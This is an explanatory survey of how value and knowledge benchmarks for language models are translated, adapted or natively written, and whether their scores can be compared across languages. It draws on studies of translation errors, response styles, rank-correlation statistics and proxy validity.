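# Translated and natively written value benchmarks for language models, and whether their scores are comparable across languages

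## Translated and natively written tests of a model's values

A value benchmark is a fixed set of questions or scenarios that researchers put to a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) to score which values it states or favours. The questions cover topics such as tradition, authority, care for strangers or the role of the state, and usually have no correct answer. Many come from questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people. According to *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), researchers draw most often on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values. They also use the World Values Survey, which polls the public in many countries, and the Political Compass Test, which places respondents on an economic and a social axis.

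People use language models in many languages, so researchers test the models' values in many languages too. If a model scores high on tradition in English and low in Korean, it may express different values to its English and Korean users, or the two tests may differ. To tell which, one needs to know where the Korean questions came from and how the model uses the answer scale in each language.

### How answers become a score

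An item on a scale of tradition might read: "Emily's parents expect her home for Thanksgiving. Her manager asks her to hold the fort at the office over the holiday and hints at a promotion. Emily should go home." The model picks a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researcher averages it with the model's answers to the other tradition items to get the model's score. Tradition is the construct, which is what the test's designers want to measure.

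The number can come from the model's written answer or from the probabilities it assigns to the five options. If those probabilities are 5, 10, 20, 45 and 20 percent, the most likely answer is 4 but the weighted average is 3.65. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compared answers from models including LLaMA 3 with World Values Survey data, and found that using only the most likely answer misestimates both the models' average closeness to human respondents and the spread of their answers.

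*Same Values, Different Languages* (2026) uses a test called C-Voices, whose items are similar to the Emily item. Each one describes a dilemma and one possible behavior, and the model rates from 0 to 4 how closely that behavior resembles the choice it would make.

A knowledge benchmark, unlike a value test, has an answer key. MMLU, a widely used English collection of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, is scored by the percentage a model gets right. The key also helps reveal bad translations. If a translator garbles a chemistry question, strong models start to miss it, and the drop in accuracy points to the fault. A model given a garbled Emily question still returns a number from 1 to 5, and there is no correct answer to check it against. Even in one language, a value score describes little more than answers to a particular test. Ye and colleagues report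 that the values models express in questionnaires often diverge from those they express in open-ended conversation.

### Four routes to a Korean question

Machine translation is the cheapest way to produce a test in another language. A weak system may translate "hold the fort" literally, as defending a fortress. Even a good system has to choose a word for Thanksgiving, and the usual Korean term, *chusugamsajeol*, brings to mind an American holiday or a church service.

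A human translator will write "keep the office running", which reads better, but the text will still refer to Emily and her Thanksgiving dinner. Survey researchers once recommended checking translations through back-translation, in which a second translator translates the text back into the original language. The University of Michigan's guidelines for cross-cultural surveys now advise against this because it is inconsistent with translation research.

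Adaptation goes further and replaces names, institutions and customs with local ones. Emily becomes Ji-woo and Thanksgiving becomes Chuseok, the autumn holiday on which many Korean families hold a rite for their ancestors. The item now reads naturally in Korean, but it is a somewhat different question, since Ji-woo would miss the rite as well as the meal.

Native authoring uses no English source item. A Korean writer testing attitudes to tradition may never think of an office setting. She might ask whether an eldest son should keep holding the yearly rites for his grandparents after his wife has asked him to stop. Some natively authored benchmarks instead take their items from texts originally written in the language, such as local school exams.

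Translation need not start from English. C-Voices was written in Chinese and then translated into other languages, so any traces of a source language would be Chinese. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, generated the dilemmas, so they are not quite equivalent to questions written by a Chinese speaker.

How common translated and natively written benchmarks are depends on how one counts. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets. Counting each dataset once for every language it covers, it found that 56 percent of the entries were translated from English, 36 percent were natively written and 8 percent were partly adapted. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024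 and found nearly the opposite, with 61.4 percent of benchmarks involving no translation and only 13.2 percent using human translators. Much of the gap probably arises because the first audit counts a dataset in thirty languages thirty times, while the second counts by paper. Both audits cover mostly knowledge, classification and question-answering tests, so neither gives a figure for value benchmarks.

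### Why a score can differ between languages

Suppose a model averages 4.0 on tradition in English and 3.0 in Korean.

The simplest reading is that the model does favour tradition less in Korean, because it learned from different texts in the two languages. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) offers this kind of reading for English and Chinese, suggesting that the models it tested may be somewhat differently aligned for the two languages. It scored them on Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. GPT's scores differed significantly between the languages on uncertainty avoidance and long-term orientation, and DeepSeek's on power distance (the acceptance of unequal power) and long-term orientation. A difference in alignment is possible, but these results don't establish it, because a significance test shows only that a gap is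 larger than chance would produce, not what caused it.

Alternatively, the item's meaning changed in translation, and the model would have given the same answer in English if the English question had meant what the Korean one did. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models on the official Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass Test, then on fresh machine translations by DeepL. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 items were worded differently. The broad pattern across languages held, and response-level agreement between the versions was about 0.945 over all models. Individual estimates were less stable. For Qwen-2.5, the gap between Spanish and French on the economic axis changed sign, from −0.312 with the official wording to 1.062 with the new one. The two versions ran in separate sessions, which may account for part of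 the change.

The remaining possibility is that the model uses the answer scale differently in the two languages. It might hold the same view of Emily's duty in both but avoid the extreme options in Korean. Psychologists call such habits in people response styles. The best known is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

The clearest evidence for models concerns the word "yes". A Japanese *hai* in reply to "Do you not agree?" confirms that the speaker does not agree, whereas an English "yes" is ambiguous. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) gave eight models up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 luna, Mistral Medium 3.5, Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For replies that opened with yes or no, a fixed rule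 scored the opening word, and Claude Sonnet 5, one of the eight models, scored the whole sentence. The two scores conflicted in an average of 3.3 percent of replies to plain questions ("Was what Finn did wrong?") and 31.3 percent of replies to negative ones ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"). But the models' judgments of the stories changed little, and the verdicts in the full sentences closely matched those in free-form replies, with a median correlation of 0.94.

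Plain questions had a milder problem, which was that models leaned towards "no" in every combination of model and language. On average, models endorsed a judgment 22 percentage points less often when the question named that judgment than when it named the opposite. The size of the lean depended heavily on the pairing of model and language, so it would not cancel out when comparing languages.

The pattern of answers across items can help to separate these explanations. If answers shift on only one item, that suggests its wording changed. A habit of agreeing raises the answers to statements both for and against tradition. But if every item on the scale favours tradition, a habit of answering low looks like a real drop in support for tradition. He and van de Vijver (2012) warn in *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* that researchers can mistake such effects for real cultural differences.

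Measurement invariance would rule out both a changed item and a changed use of the scale. A test has it when respondents with the same level of a trait answer alike, whatever their group or language. The trait is latent, so researchers infer it from the pattern of answers to several items instead of observing it directly. *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, a study of an intelligence test for children, states that a test should reveal differences between people only where they differ in the attribute it measures. He and van de Vijver compare the problem to road distances, which can be measured in either kilometres or miles but must be converted to the same unit before they are compared. Invariance is therefore a property of a comparison, not of a questionnaire alone. Psychologists check it in steps of increasing strictness, and direct comparison of averages requires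 the strictest of the usual steps. With language models, the English and Korean versions of the test take the place of two groups of people.

### Agreement between rankings

Many benchmark comparisons skip that check and use an easier one, which is whether two tests rank the models in the same order. Here are made-up scores for tradition for four models in three languages, with each model's rank in brackets.

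| Model | English | Korean | Spanish | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 (1) | 3.0 (1) | 3.6 (2) | 4 |
| B | 3.8 (2) | 2.4 (3) | 3.9 (1) | 6 |
| C | 3.2 (3) | 2.7 (2) | 3.3 (3) | 8 |
| D | 2.5 (4) | 1.9 (4) | 2.8 (4) | 12 |

Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings by checking, for every pair of models, whether the same model ranks higher in both languages. Four models make six pairs. The English and Korean rankings order five of these pairs the same way and differ on one, B against C, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values around 0. A variant called tau-b corrects for ties.

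Kendall's W extends the idea to several rankings at once, and runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. If all three languages agreed perfectly, the sums of ranks would be 3, 6, 9 and 12; if there were no agreement, every sum would be 7.5. W is the total of the squared distances of the actual sums from 7.5, divided by the largest possible total. Here the total is 35 out of a maximum of 45, so W is 0.78.

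Both coefficients use only the ranking of the models, not the size of their scores. Every model in the table scores between 0.5 and 1.4 points lower in Korean than in English, and tau would be the same if every Korean score were a further half point lower. The coefficients are also coarse when there are few models. With four, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking changes tau by about 0.33.

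Two tests can also rank models similarly without measuring the same thing. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ranked 29 models, from families including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, on translated MMLU and on native tests in Nordic and Baltic languages. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b) ranged from 0.51 to 0.89, but they point out that strong models do well on almost any knowledge test, which could by itself make the rankings match. On a value benchmark, differences in how readily models agree with statements could have the same effect.

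### Shared items or local ones

Translated tests make scores easier to compare because each version has the same items. A researcher can match the English and Korean answers item by item and check whether each question works the same way in both languages. But the items carry traces of English, both in their subject matter, such as Thanksgiving, and in translationese, the features of wording that mark a text as a translation.

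Native tests avoid those traces, but they have no items in common. If a model scores 4.0 on Emily's dilemma and its companion items and 3.0 on a set of Korean questions about ancestral rites, the difference could come from the model or from the questions, and without shared items we can't tell which. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* raises the same problem with knowledge tests.

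The 2026 paper uses INCLUDE, a collection of native exam questions, as an example. INCLUDE tests German on driving-licence questions and French on other topics, so its scores mix skill in the language with the difficulty of the task.

Survey researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. The University of Michigan's *Advantages and Constraints on Different Approaches to Question Design* contrasts asking the same questions in translation with asking different questions in each country. Translated questions can be compared one by one, but they can lose local detail and leave parts of the subject uncovered. Writing different questions for each country lets researchers choose the most informative ones for each population but makes question-by-question comparison harder to justify. He and van de Vijver make the stronger claim that a newly assembled local test precludes any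 numerical comparison of scores across cultures, and they add that local validity and comparability can be incompatible goals.

They also show why one might accept that drawback. Filial piety includes respect and care for parents in most cultures, but in Chinese culture it extends to obedience and unlimited responsibility. A translated Western scale would miss that part, however good the translation. Adapted tests are a middle option, since statistical methods can handle versions that overlap only partly, as long as there are not too many local items.

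Few studies directly compare translated and native value benchmarks, and the most direct evidence comes from knowledge benchmarks. With these, researchers can give the same models a translated exam and a local one, score both against a key, and compare the results with an outside standard. Wu and colleagues found that scores on CMMLU, a test made from Chinese material, correlated at 0.68 with human judgments of the models, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for equivalents translated into Chinese. *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024) compared models tuned on native instructions with models tuned on translated ones. It found a notable difference between the two groups on native benchmarks and on tests that require the model to generate text, but not on other kinds of test.

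These results apply only partly to value benchmarks. Awkward wording and foreign subject matter can affect either kind of test. But a model that is better at chemistry should score higher on any fair chemistry exam, in any language, while there is no similar guarantee that a model whose answers favor Emily's parents will also favor the ancestral rites.

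## How translation changes test items and scores

Even a translation without mistakes differs from text originally written in the same language. Church, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging trends*, measured this on Wikipedia by deleting a random word or word fragment from each of 10,000 sentences and having a language model guess it. A French model guessed correctly in 50.4 percent of sentences originally written in French, but in 34.6 percent of sentences translated into French. The gaps for Russian and Spanish were about four points each. Wikipedia's quality control is good enough that native speakers may not notice the translation. A second measure, based on the translation model NLLB, also differed between the two kinds of text, but in the opposite direction for most languages, so translated text isn't simply harder for every model.

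Professional translators usually work into their stronger language. Benchmark translation mostly goes from English into languages that machines handle less well, which Church and colleagues call the wrong direction.

### Four faults in translated items

An outright translation error changes the item's meaning. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from the moral questions in MMLU. In French, the answer "Wrong" became *Faux*, which means "false", so a question about whether an act is immoral became one about whether something is untrue. In Slovenian, the options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" both became *Ni napačno, ni napačno*, so the model could no longer choose between them.

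Literal translation mostly keeps the meaning but reads unnaturally. HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description, has an item about a girl who does a high jump and makes it over the bar. In *Recovered in Translation*, Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026) found an existing Ukrainian version that says, roughly, she "passed across the crossbar". With idioms, a near-literal translation can easily be wrong. Church and colleagues found "cream skimming", which means taking the easy cases first, translated into French as *la crème de la crème*, which means the best of the best.

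A translation can also give away the answer. Winogrande tests common sense by asking which of two nouns fills a blank. In one item, people worry that wine will ruin a bed and a blanket, but one of the two is not ruined. The English verb "was" fits either noun, but Ukrainian past-tense verbs agree with the gender of their subject. The translation used the neuter *bulo*, which fits the word for bed but not the word for blanket, so a model can answer from grammar alone. Yukhymenko and colleagues fixed this by printing all the possible verb endings. They attribute many such faults to translating questions and answer options separately.

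Grammar can add information to a translated value item, even though the item has no correct answer to reveal. For example, a Ukrainian past-tense verb has to indicate the manager's sex, which the English phrase "the manager" doesn't specify. Translators also get gender wrong. The French version of one MMLU medical question introduces a 14-year-old boy and later calls him *cette patiente*, a female patient. A change like that could by itself shift a model's answer to a dilemma about family duty.

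The fourth fault is leaving English or American content in place. ARC, a set of US grade-school science questions, includes one about why Nevada gets so little rain. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is sensible to ask in Icelandic. But replacing such content can also introduce errors. In one Icelandic version of ARC, swapping foreign names for local ones turned Louis Pasteur into Louis Guðmundsson in a question about treating milk to reduce bacteria.

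### What errors cost on a knowledge test

In a May 2026 study, Thellmann and colleagues estimated how much translation errors lower scores. They used EU20, a set of five English benchmarks translated with DeepL into 20 European languages. For each of nine languages, one professional translator checked 25 items. The translators marked the words at fault, classified each error as one of accuracy or fluency, rated it major or minor, and wrote a corrected version.

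Those 225 items were too few to estimate an effect on scores, so four language models annotated a larger set in the same way. GPT-5.2 came closest to the human annotations, with an overlap score (F1) of 0.55 out of 1. Mistral-Large, GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-4 Scout scored between 0.13 and 0.23.

Some errors were already in the English originals. One ARC item has "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German version repeats the mistake. To avoid counting such cases as translation errors, the researchers had GPT-5.2 annotate the English originals separately. This gave them 651 pairs of an item and a target language, from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K (a set of school maths problems). Eight open-weight models with about 5.6 to 111 billion parameters answered the questions in English and in translation: Aya Expanse, Command A, Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.1, Pharia-1, Phi-4, Qwen2.5 and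 Salamandra.

The researchers then fitted this equation to the answers:

Pr(correct in translation) = σ(β_T·T + β_S·S + β_EN·y_EN + C)

T is 1 if the translation contains at least one error, and S is 1 if the English original has at least one fault. y_EN is 1 if the same model answered the English question correctly. C accounts for general differences between languages, datasets and models, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The coefficient β_T measures how much less likely a correct answer is when the translation has an error, with the other terms held constant.

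An error lowered that probability by 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on which language model annotated the errors. Among items that the tested model had solved in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. Faults in the English source lowered the probability by about 3.5 points, but this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. According to GPT-5.2's annotations, 63 percent of the translated answers involved an item with an error, which implies an overall drop of about 4.3 points.

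These annotations are noisy. On the 225 items that the translators had checked, five automatic annotators (the four language models and a translation-scoring system) agreed little better than chance about which items contained an error. Such noise usually makes an effect look smaller than it is, so the true loss may be larger. But the result is a correlation, and items that are hard to translate may also be hard to answer for other reasons.

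Thellmann and colleagues used the equation to predict each model's score with all translation errors removed. The predicted scores were roughly 1 to 4.6 points higher, but the ranking of the models hardly changed (the old and new rankings correlated at about 0.999). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the equation has a single β_T for all eight models, so removing the errors raises every score by a similar amount. The prediction would miss a model whose score drops unusually far on poor translations.

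### Cues inherited from English

Errors lower scores, but traces of English might raise them. *Gold vs. Translation* cites evidence that models trained on translated data adapt to its quirks, then look better than they are on benchmarks with the same quirks. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, a paper from May 2026, tried to separate this gain from the damage done by bad translation. They define the two parts as follows:

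score on the translated test − score on a natural version = TT + E

TT, the translation tax, is the gain in score from cues left over from the source language. E is the effect of distorted meaning, which normally lowers the score. The natural version is the same items as a native writer would have phrased them. No such version exists, so Lin and colleagues estimated the translation tax indirectly, using Chinese translations of English tests.

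In one experiment, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini answer questions in the original English and again after the questions had been translated into Chinese and back. If this round trip preserves the meaning but removes the cues in the wording, any drop in score measures how much those cues had raised it. To limit translation noise, they discarded items whose wording changed too much. The average drop was 2.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.1 to 4.4. Without GPT-5.4-mini, which often returned blank answers, the drop was 1.5 points and the interval included zero. They acknowledge that any remaining translation noise would also lower scores.

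They also compared scores on translated MMLU with scores on the 545 native Chinese exam questions in INCLUDE. The three OpenAI models did about equally well on both. DeepSeek-chat scored 7.8 points lower on the translated test, and Qwen-Max 12.5 points lower. GLM-4.5 scored 4.0 points higher on it, but that gap could be due to chance. Models with a lot of Chinese training may well handle native Chinese better than translated Chinese. They may also know more of what Chinese regional exams cover. Because the two tests share no items, the comparison can't separate these explanations.

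In the only method that kept the content of the questions fixed, DeepSeek-chat rewrote 119 translated questions in more natural Chinese, and five models answered both versions. Scores were an average of 2.5 points higher on the rewritten questions, but the interval included zero. They rose by 10.3 points on items labelled "high-residue" and fell by 1.5 points on "low-residue" items. Lin and colleagues take this to show that some items are more sensitive to translation than others.

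The item selection undermines that conclusion. An item counted as high-residue if all three OpenAI models solved it in English but at least one failed it in Chinese, and as low-residue if all three solved both versions. Those three models were also among the five in the comparison. A model will tend to score higher on a second attempt at items chosen because it failed them, while its score on items it has already solved can only stay the same or fall. The contrast could therefore appear even if the rewriting had no effect. A gain from natural wording is also evidence against a tax as the paper defines it, because it means the translated phrasing was lowering scores.

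The paper's broader claim, that no single number can correct for translation, is better supported. A higher score on a new translation is ambiguous for the same reason. Yukhymenko and colleagues retranslated several benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then tested Gemma 3 (4B and 12B), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B. Scores rose by an average of 3.4 points on Winogrande and 0.9 on MMLU. They treat the rise as evidence of better translation, which it may be, but leaked answers would also raise scores. On Bulgarian Winogrande, models scored 0.7 to 3.5 points higher on an older version made with professional translators than on the new one.

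### An audit of Icelandic benchmarks

Most of these results concern languages with plenty of text online, but Ingimundarson and colleagues studied Icelandic, which has far less. Three of them, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, rated samples from 12 benchmarks as valid, flawed or severely flawed.

They found no valid items among 250 from the machine-translated HellaSwag. In machine-translated MMLU, fewer than 10 percent were valid, though the sample had only 28 items. In two Icelandic versions of ARC, 20 and 55 percent were valid. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had translated both, so knowing only which system translated a test is little help in judging its quality. In the weaker version, one item consisted of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. By contrast, the sample from Winogrande, which people had translated and adapted, contained no severely flawed items.

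However, a benchmark described as human-translated may contain machine translation. According to its paper, fluent experts translated Belebele, a reading test, without machine help. Yet in one Icelandic question whose options are countries and other political territories, the correct answer, Turkey, appears as *kalkúnn*, the word for the bird. The auditors suspect that the translators used machine translation.

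The raters often knew which tests were machine-made and may have judged them more harshly as a result. They also did not measure the effect on scores, and a strong model may understand clumsy Icelandic well enough to answer correctly. But other research supports their caution. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) translated tests for four tasks into 198 languages and concluded that machine translation is not yet a fully reliable basis for evaluation.

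Translation can preserve moral content much better in a larger language. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) used a language model to check English online posts translated into Polish, and the model found no problem in 94.6 percent of them. That figure isn't comparable with the Icelandic ones, because a language model judged the Polish posts, while linguists judged the Icelandic test items. The few serious errors in the Polish posts included some reversals of meaning, which matter more in a moral text than clumsy grammar does.

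### What the usual checks miss

Researchers who translate value tests rarely commission an audit like the Icelandic one. *Geometry of Values* (2026), a fairly typical example, used Google Translate to translate English ethical dilemmas into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese, then checked a small sample by back-translation and with native speakers. The paper states that its results do not test whether the dilemmas mean the same thing morally across cultures.

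Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) report back-translation results in more detail in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* They used GPT-4.1 to generate 144 English scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and translated them into seven languages with Google Translate. They then asked eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, for their views on the restrictions. Most models endorsed the restrictions more strongly in Chinese and Hindi than in English, so translation quality matters a good deal.

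To check the translations, the researchers translated the scenarios back into English and compared them with the originals in two ways. Word overlap (ROUGE-1) measures how many words the two texts share. Embedding similarity compares the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each text's meaning. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

| Language | Average similarity | Lowest similarity | Average word overlap | Lowest word overlap |
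|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.955 | 0.876 | 0.825 | 0.751 |
| Chinese | 0.952 | 0.838 | 0.763 | 0.664 |
| Russian | 0.922 | 0.144 | 0.750 | 0.656 |
| Zulu | 0.812 | 0.540 | 0.578 | 0.195 |

Zulu scored clearly worse, and Samway and colleagues advise caution with its results. But a low score could come from errors in the translation into Zulu, which would affect the test, or in the translation back, which would not. One Russian scenario has a similarity of only 0.144, as if the two texts were nearly unrelated, yet every Russian scenario scores at least 0.656 on word overlap. At least one of the two measures must be misleading about that text.

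A translation can score high and still contain serious faults. One scenario describes a hurricane that leaves much of a country "without power", meaning electricity. The Chinese version uses 权力 (*quanli*), which means "authority". A back-translation could easily turn this into "power" again, so the check would miss the error. In the same scenario, the government puts cameras in emergency shelters and argues that monitoring deters crime. The Romanian version uses *determină*, which means "causes". This reverses part of the government's argument, but one wrong verb in about 150 words will barely change either measure.

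Some researchers use scores for the similarity between original and translated text to argue that translation does not explain their results. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) compared moral judgments in Chinese and English by models including DeepSeek, Ernie and GLM. The set of stories with the closer translations (average similarity 0.79, against 0.71 for the other set) produced the larger effects, the opposite of what poor translation should cause. This is reasonable evidence that the effects don't come from generally poor translation, but weaker evidence that they don't come from a few reversed meanings, which an average would hide. The two sets also contained different stories, which could explain why their effects differed.

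A language model can also check whether a translation kept the original meaning, as *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025) did with GPT-5 and Qwen on samples of its questions and answers. How many errors this catches depends on the model, given that GPT-5.2 and LLaMA-4 Scout differed widely in how closely they matched the professional translators.

Review by native speakers is the strongest of these checks, because a bilingual reader would probably notice the Chinese and Romanian faults. Its results depend on what reviewers are told to judge. Crowd workers rated the fluency of an Icelandic question-answering test written by a language model at about 2.68 out of 3, but Ingimundarson and colleagues judged fewer than half of its items valid. One question asks for the parents of a man who doesn't appear in the accompanying article, a fault that a fluency rating can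 miss. Reviewers also differ in strictness. When two people checked 50 of the rewritten Chinese questions for Lin and colleagues, one passed 49 and the other 46. The stricter reviewer's objections included a confusion between a half-sister and a step-sister, which could matter a great deal in a question about family obligations.

Translation can also change a score after the model has answered. Samway and colleagues translated non-English replies into English before GPT-4.1 rated them. In a separate check, Gemma 3 27B rated Zulu replies as more favourable to restricting rights when judging them in English than in Zulu.

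### Auditing a test without an answer key

Lin and colleagues found that two history items in Chinese MMLU were different questions from the English items with the same numbers. They noticed the mismatch by comparing the answer keys, which listed different letters as correct. In a value test, the same mismatch would look like a difference between languages.

An answer key also means that translation errors tend to lower scores, which is why Thellmann and colleagues could report the effect as a number of points lost. A mistranslated value item can raise or lower the score, and the direction may differ between models. For example, a translation that makes a restriction sound milder might lead one model to support it without changing another's answer. So scores can't be corrected by adding back a typical loss, and even the finding that rankings hold despite translation errors may not apply to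 value tests.

Finally, Thellmann and colleagues could use the answer key to see which questions a model already answered correctly in English, so if it failed the translated version, they had reason to suspect the translation. In a value benchmark, the gap between a model's answers in two languages is what the researcher wants to measure, so it can't also be used as evidence of a faulty translation. Suppose a model rates the cameras in the shelters at 3 out of 5 in English and 2 in Romanian. The lower rating could reflect a stronger commitment to privacy in Romanian, or it could equally be a sensible response to a translation that says the cameras cause crime.

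## Translated MMLU compared with native exams in five languages

Even a flawless Swedish translation of MMLU would be an American test. It might poorly predict how a model would do on Swedish exams, which matters to someone choosing a model for Swedish schools. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann and colleagues gave 29 models both translated and local tests to find out when a translated test can replace a local one.

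### Seven pairs of tests

The translated questions came from MMLU. DeepL had translated about 2,800 of them into each of five languages: Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian. The researchers paired these with seven sets of questions written in the same languages:

- Skolprov has 545 questions from Swedish exams, 340 of them from licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists.
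- Exam-ET has 1,614 questions from Estonian school exams.
- INCLUDE supplies two sets of exam questions, 224 in Estonian and 534 in Lithuanian.
- DanishCitizenTest has 668 questions from Denmark's citizenship and residence tests.
- NRK-Quiz has 3,600 quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster.
- SwedishFacts has 1,292 questions about Swedish people and events. It is the only set in which the model writes its own answer instead of picking an option.

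All 29 models have open weights, so the results don't cover the leading closed models. They range in size from SmolLM2 (0.36 billion parameters) to Mistral Large (123 billion), and include Command A, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-20b.

### Allowing for general ability

The two kinds of test mostly ranked the models alike, possibly just because strong models do well on almost any test. Spelling and arithmetic tests would also rank children aged five to fifteen similarly, since older children do better at both. Learning whether good spellers tend to be good at arithmetic requires comparing children of the same age.

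For language models, Thellmann and colleagues replaced age with two measures. One was size, as the logarithm of the number of parameters. The other was proficiency in the language, which they took from the model's score on Belebele, the reading test whose Icelandic version turned Turkey into a bird. They then fitted two equations to the 29 models for each pair of tests:

baseline: native score = a + b₁·log(size) + b₂·Belebele + error

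extended: native score = a + b₁·log(size) + b₂·Belebele + b₃·translated MMLU + error

R² is the share of the variation in native scores that an equation accounts for. It is 0 if the equation does no better than guessing the average for every model, and 1 if it predicts every score exactly. ΔR², the difference between the two equations' R², is the additional share accounted for by the translated score once size and proficiency are known. The researchers call this incremental proxy validity, with the translated test as the proxy.

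Model size and Swedish reading scores together explained 85.6 percent of the variation in Skolprov scores (R² = 0.856). Adding the translated MMLU score raised R² to 0.984 (ΔR² = 0.128), explaining most of the remaining variation.

### Four robust results, two marginal and one null

An extra predictor can never lower R² on the data used to fit the equation, so a small gain may mean nothing. Thellmann and colleagues called a result robust if the gain was statistically significant, the 95 percent interval for b₃ excluded zero, and b₃ stayed positive and significant after they removed any one of the 17 model families. A significant gain that failed one of the other conditions was marginal. A result was null if the gain was not significant and the interval included zero.

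| Native test | Tau-b | Baseline R² | ΔR² | Share of remaining variation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | 0.89 | 0.856 | 0.128 | 89% | robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 0.87 | 0.890 | 0.076 | 69% | robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | 0.85 | 0.934 | 0.041 | 62% | robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | 0.88 | 0.954 | 0.024 | 53% | robust |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 0.72 | 0.818 | 0.059 | 32% | marginal |
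| DanishCitizenTest | 0.82 | 0.951 | 0.009 | 18% | marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 0.51 | 0.353 | 0.035 | 5% | null |

The fifth column divides ΔR² by the variation that the baseline left unexplained. ΔR² alone can be misleading: SwedishFacts has a larger ΔR² than Exam-ET, but the translated score explained about half of the 4.6 percent of variation left on Exam-ET and hardly any of the 65 percent left on SwedishFacts.

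The marginal results depended on which models were in the sample. The Danish result was no longer significant without the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models, and neither was the Estonian INCLUDE result without Qwen. The Estonian set is also the smallest, so its scores are the noisiest.

For SwedishFacts, p was 0.242, meaning that a gain this large would occur about a quarter of the time even if the translated score carried no extra information. The interval for b₃ runs from −0.10 to 0.33, so this is weak evidence of no relationship. It also isn't clear that Swedish content explains this result, because SwedishFacts is the only open-ended test of the seven.

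Open-ended tests pick up behaviour that multiple-choice tests don't, such as declining to answer. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 recent models on 1,064 open-ended questions about local culture, written by native speakers of 11 languages. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no definite answer to 38.8 percent of the questions, compared with 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had more correct answers overall (55.1 percent against 39.5), but Claude was right more often when it did answer (64.5 percent against 56.1). Their ranking therefore depends on how the scoring treats non-answers. Differences in how often models answer could also weaken the match between SwedishFacts and translated MMLU, even if the Swedish content had no effect.

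Model size is also an imperfect control for ability, since a recent small model can beat a much larger old one. So the researchers repeated the analysis with each model's English MMLU score as a third control, and the translated score still added significant information for six of the seven pairs. The exception was SwedishFacts (p = 0.092). On Skolprov, adding the English score raised the baseline R² only from 0.856 to 0.882, and adding the Swedish translation's score then raised it to 0.987. The translated test seems to measure something that English MMLU and Belebele don't, either skill at using knowledge in Swedish or perhaps just skill at answering multiple-choice questions in Swedish.

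Even when overall agreement between two tests is robust, they may rank different models first. Skolprov and translated MMLU had the same top five models, but only one model was in the top three on both. The 29 models also vary widely in ability, which makes overall agreement easier to reach. Seven of them have 1.7 billion parameters or fewer.

### Questions that depend on culture

Thellmann and colleagues attribute the pattern to the content of the questions. Skolprov is mostly medicine, mathematics and physics, which MMLU also covers, whereas MMLU has no questions about Swedish celebrities. To examine this, they labelled questions as culturally sensitive or culturally agnostic, using a scheme from an earlier project.

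Global-MMLU is a version of MMLU in 42 languages. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators review 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject. At least three people judged whether answering each question required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of them chose the same one of these three categories, and 28 percent of the questions did. Among the sensitive questions tagged with a culture, 86.5 percent concerned Western culture. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9 percent concerned North America or Europe.

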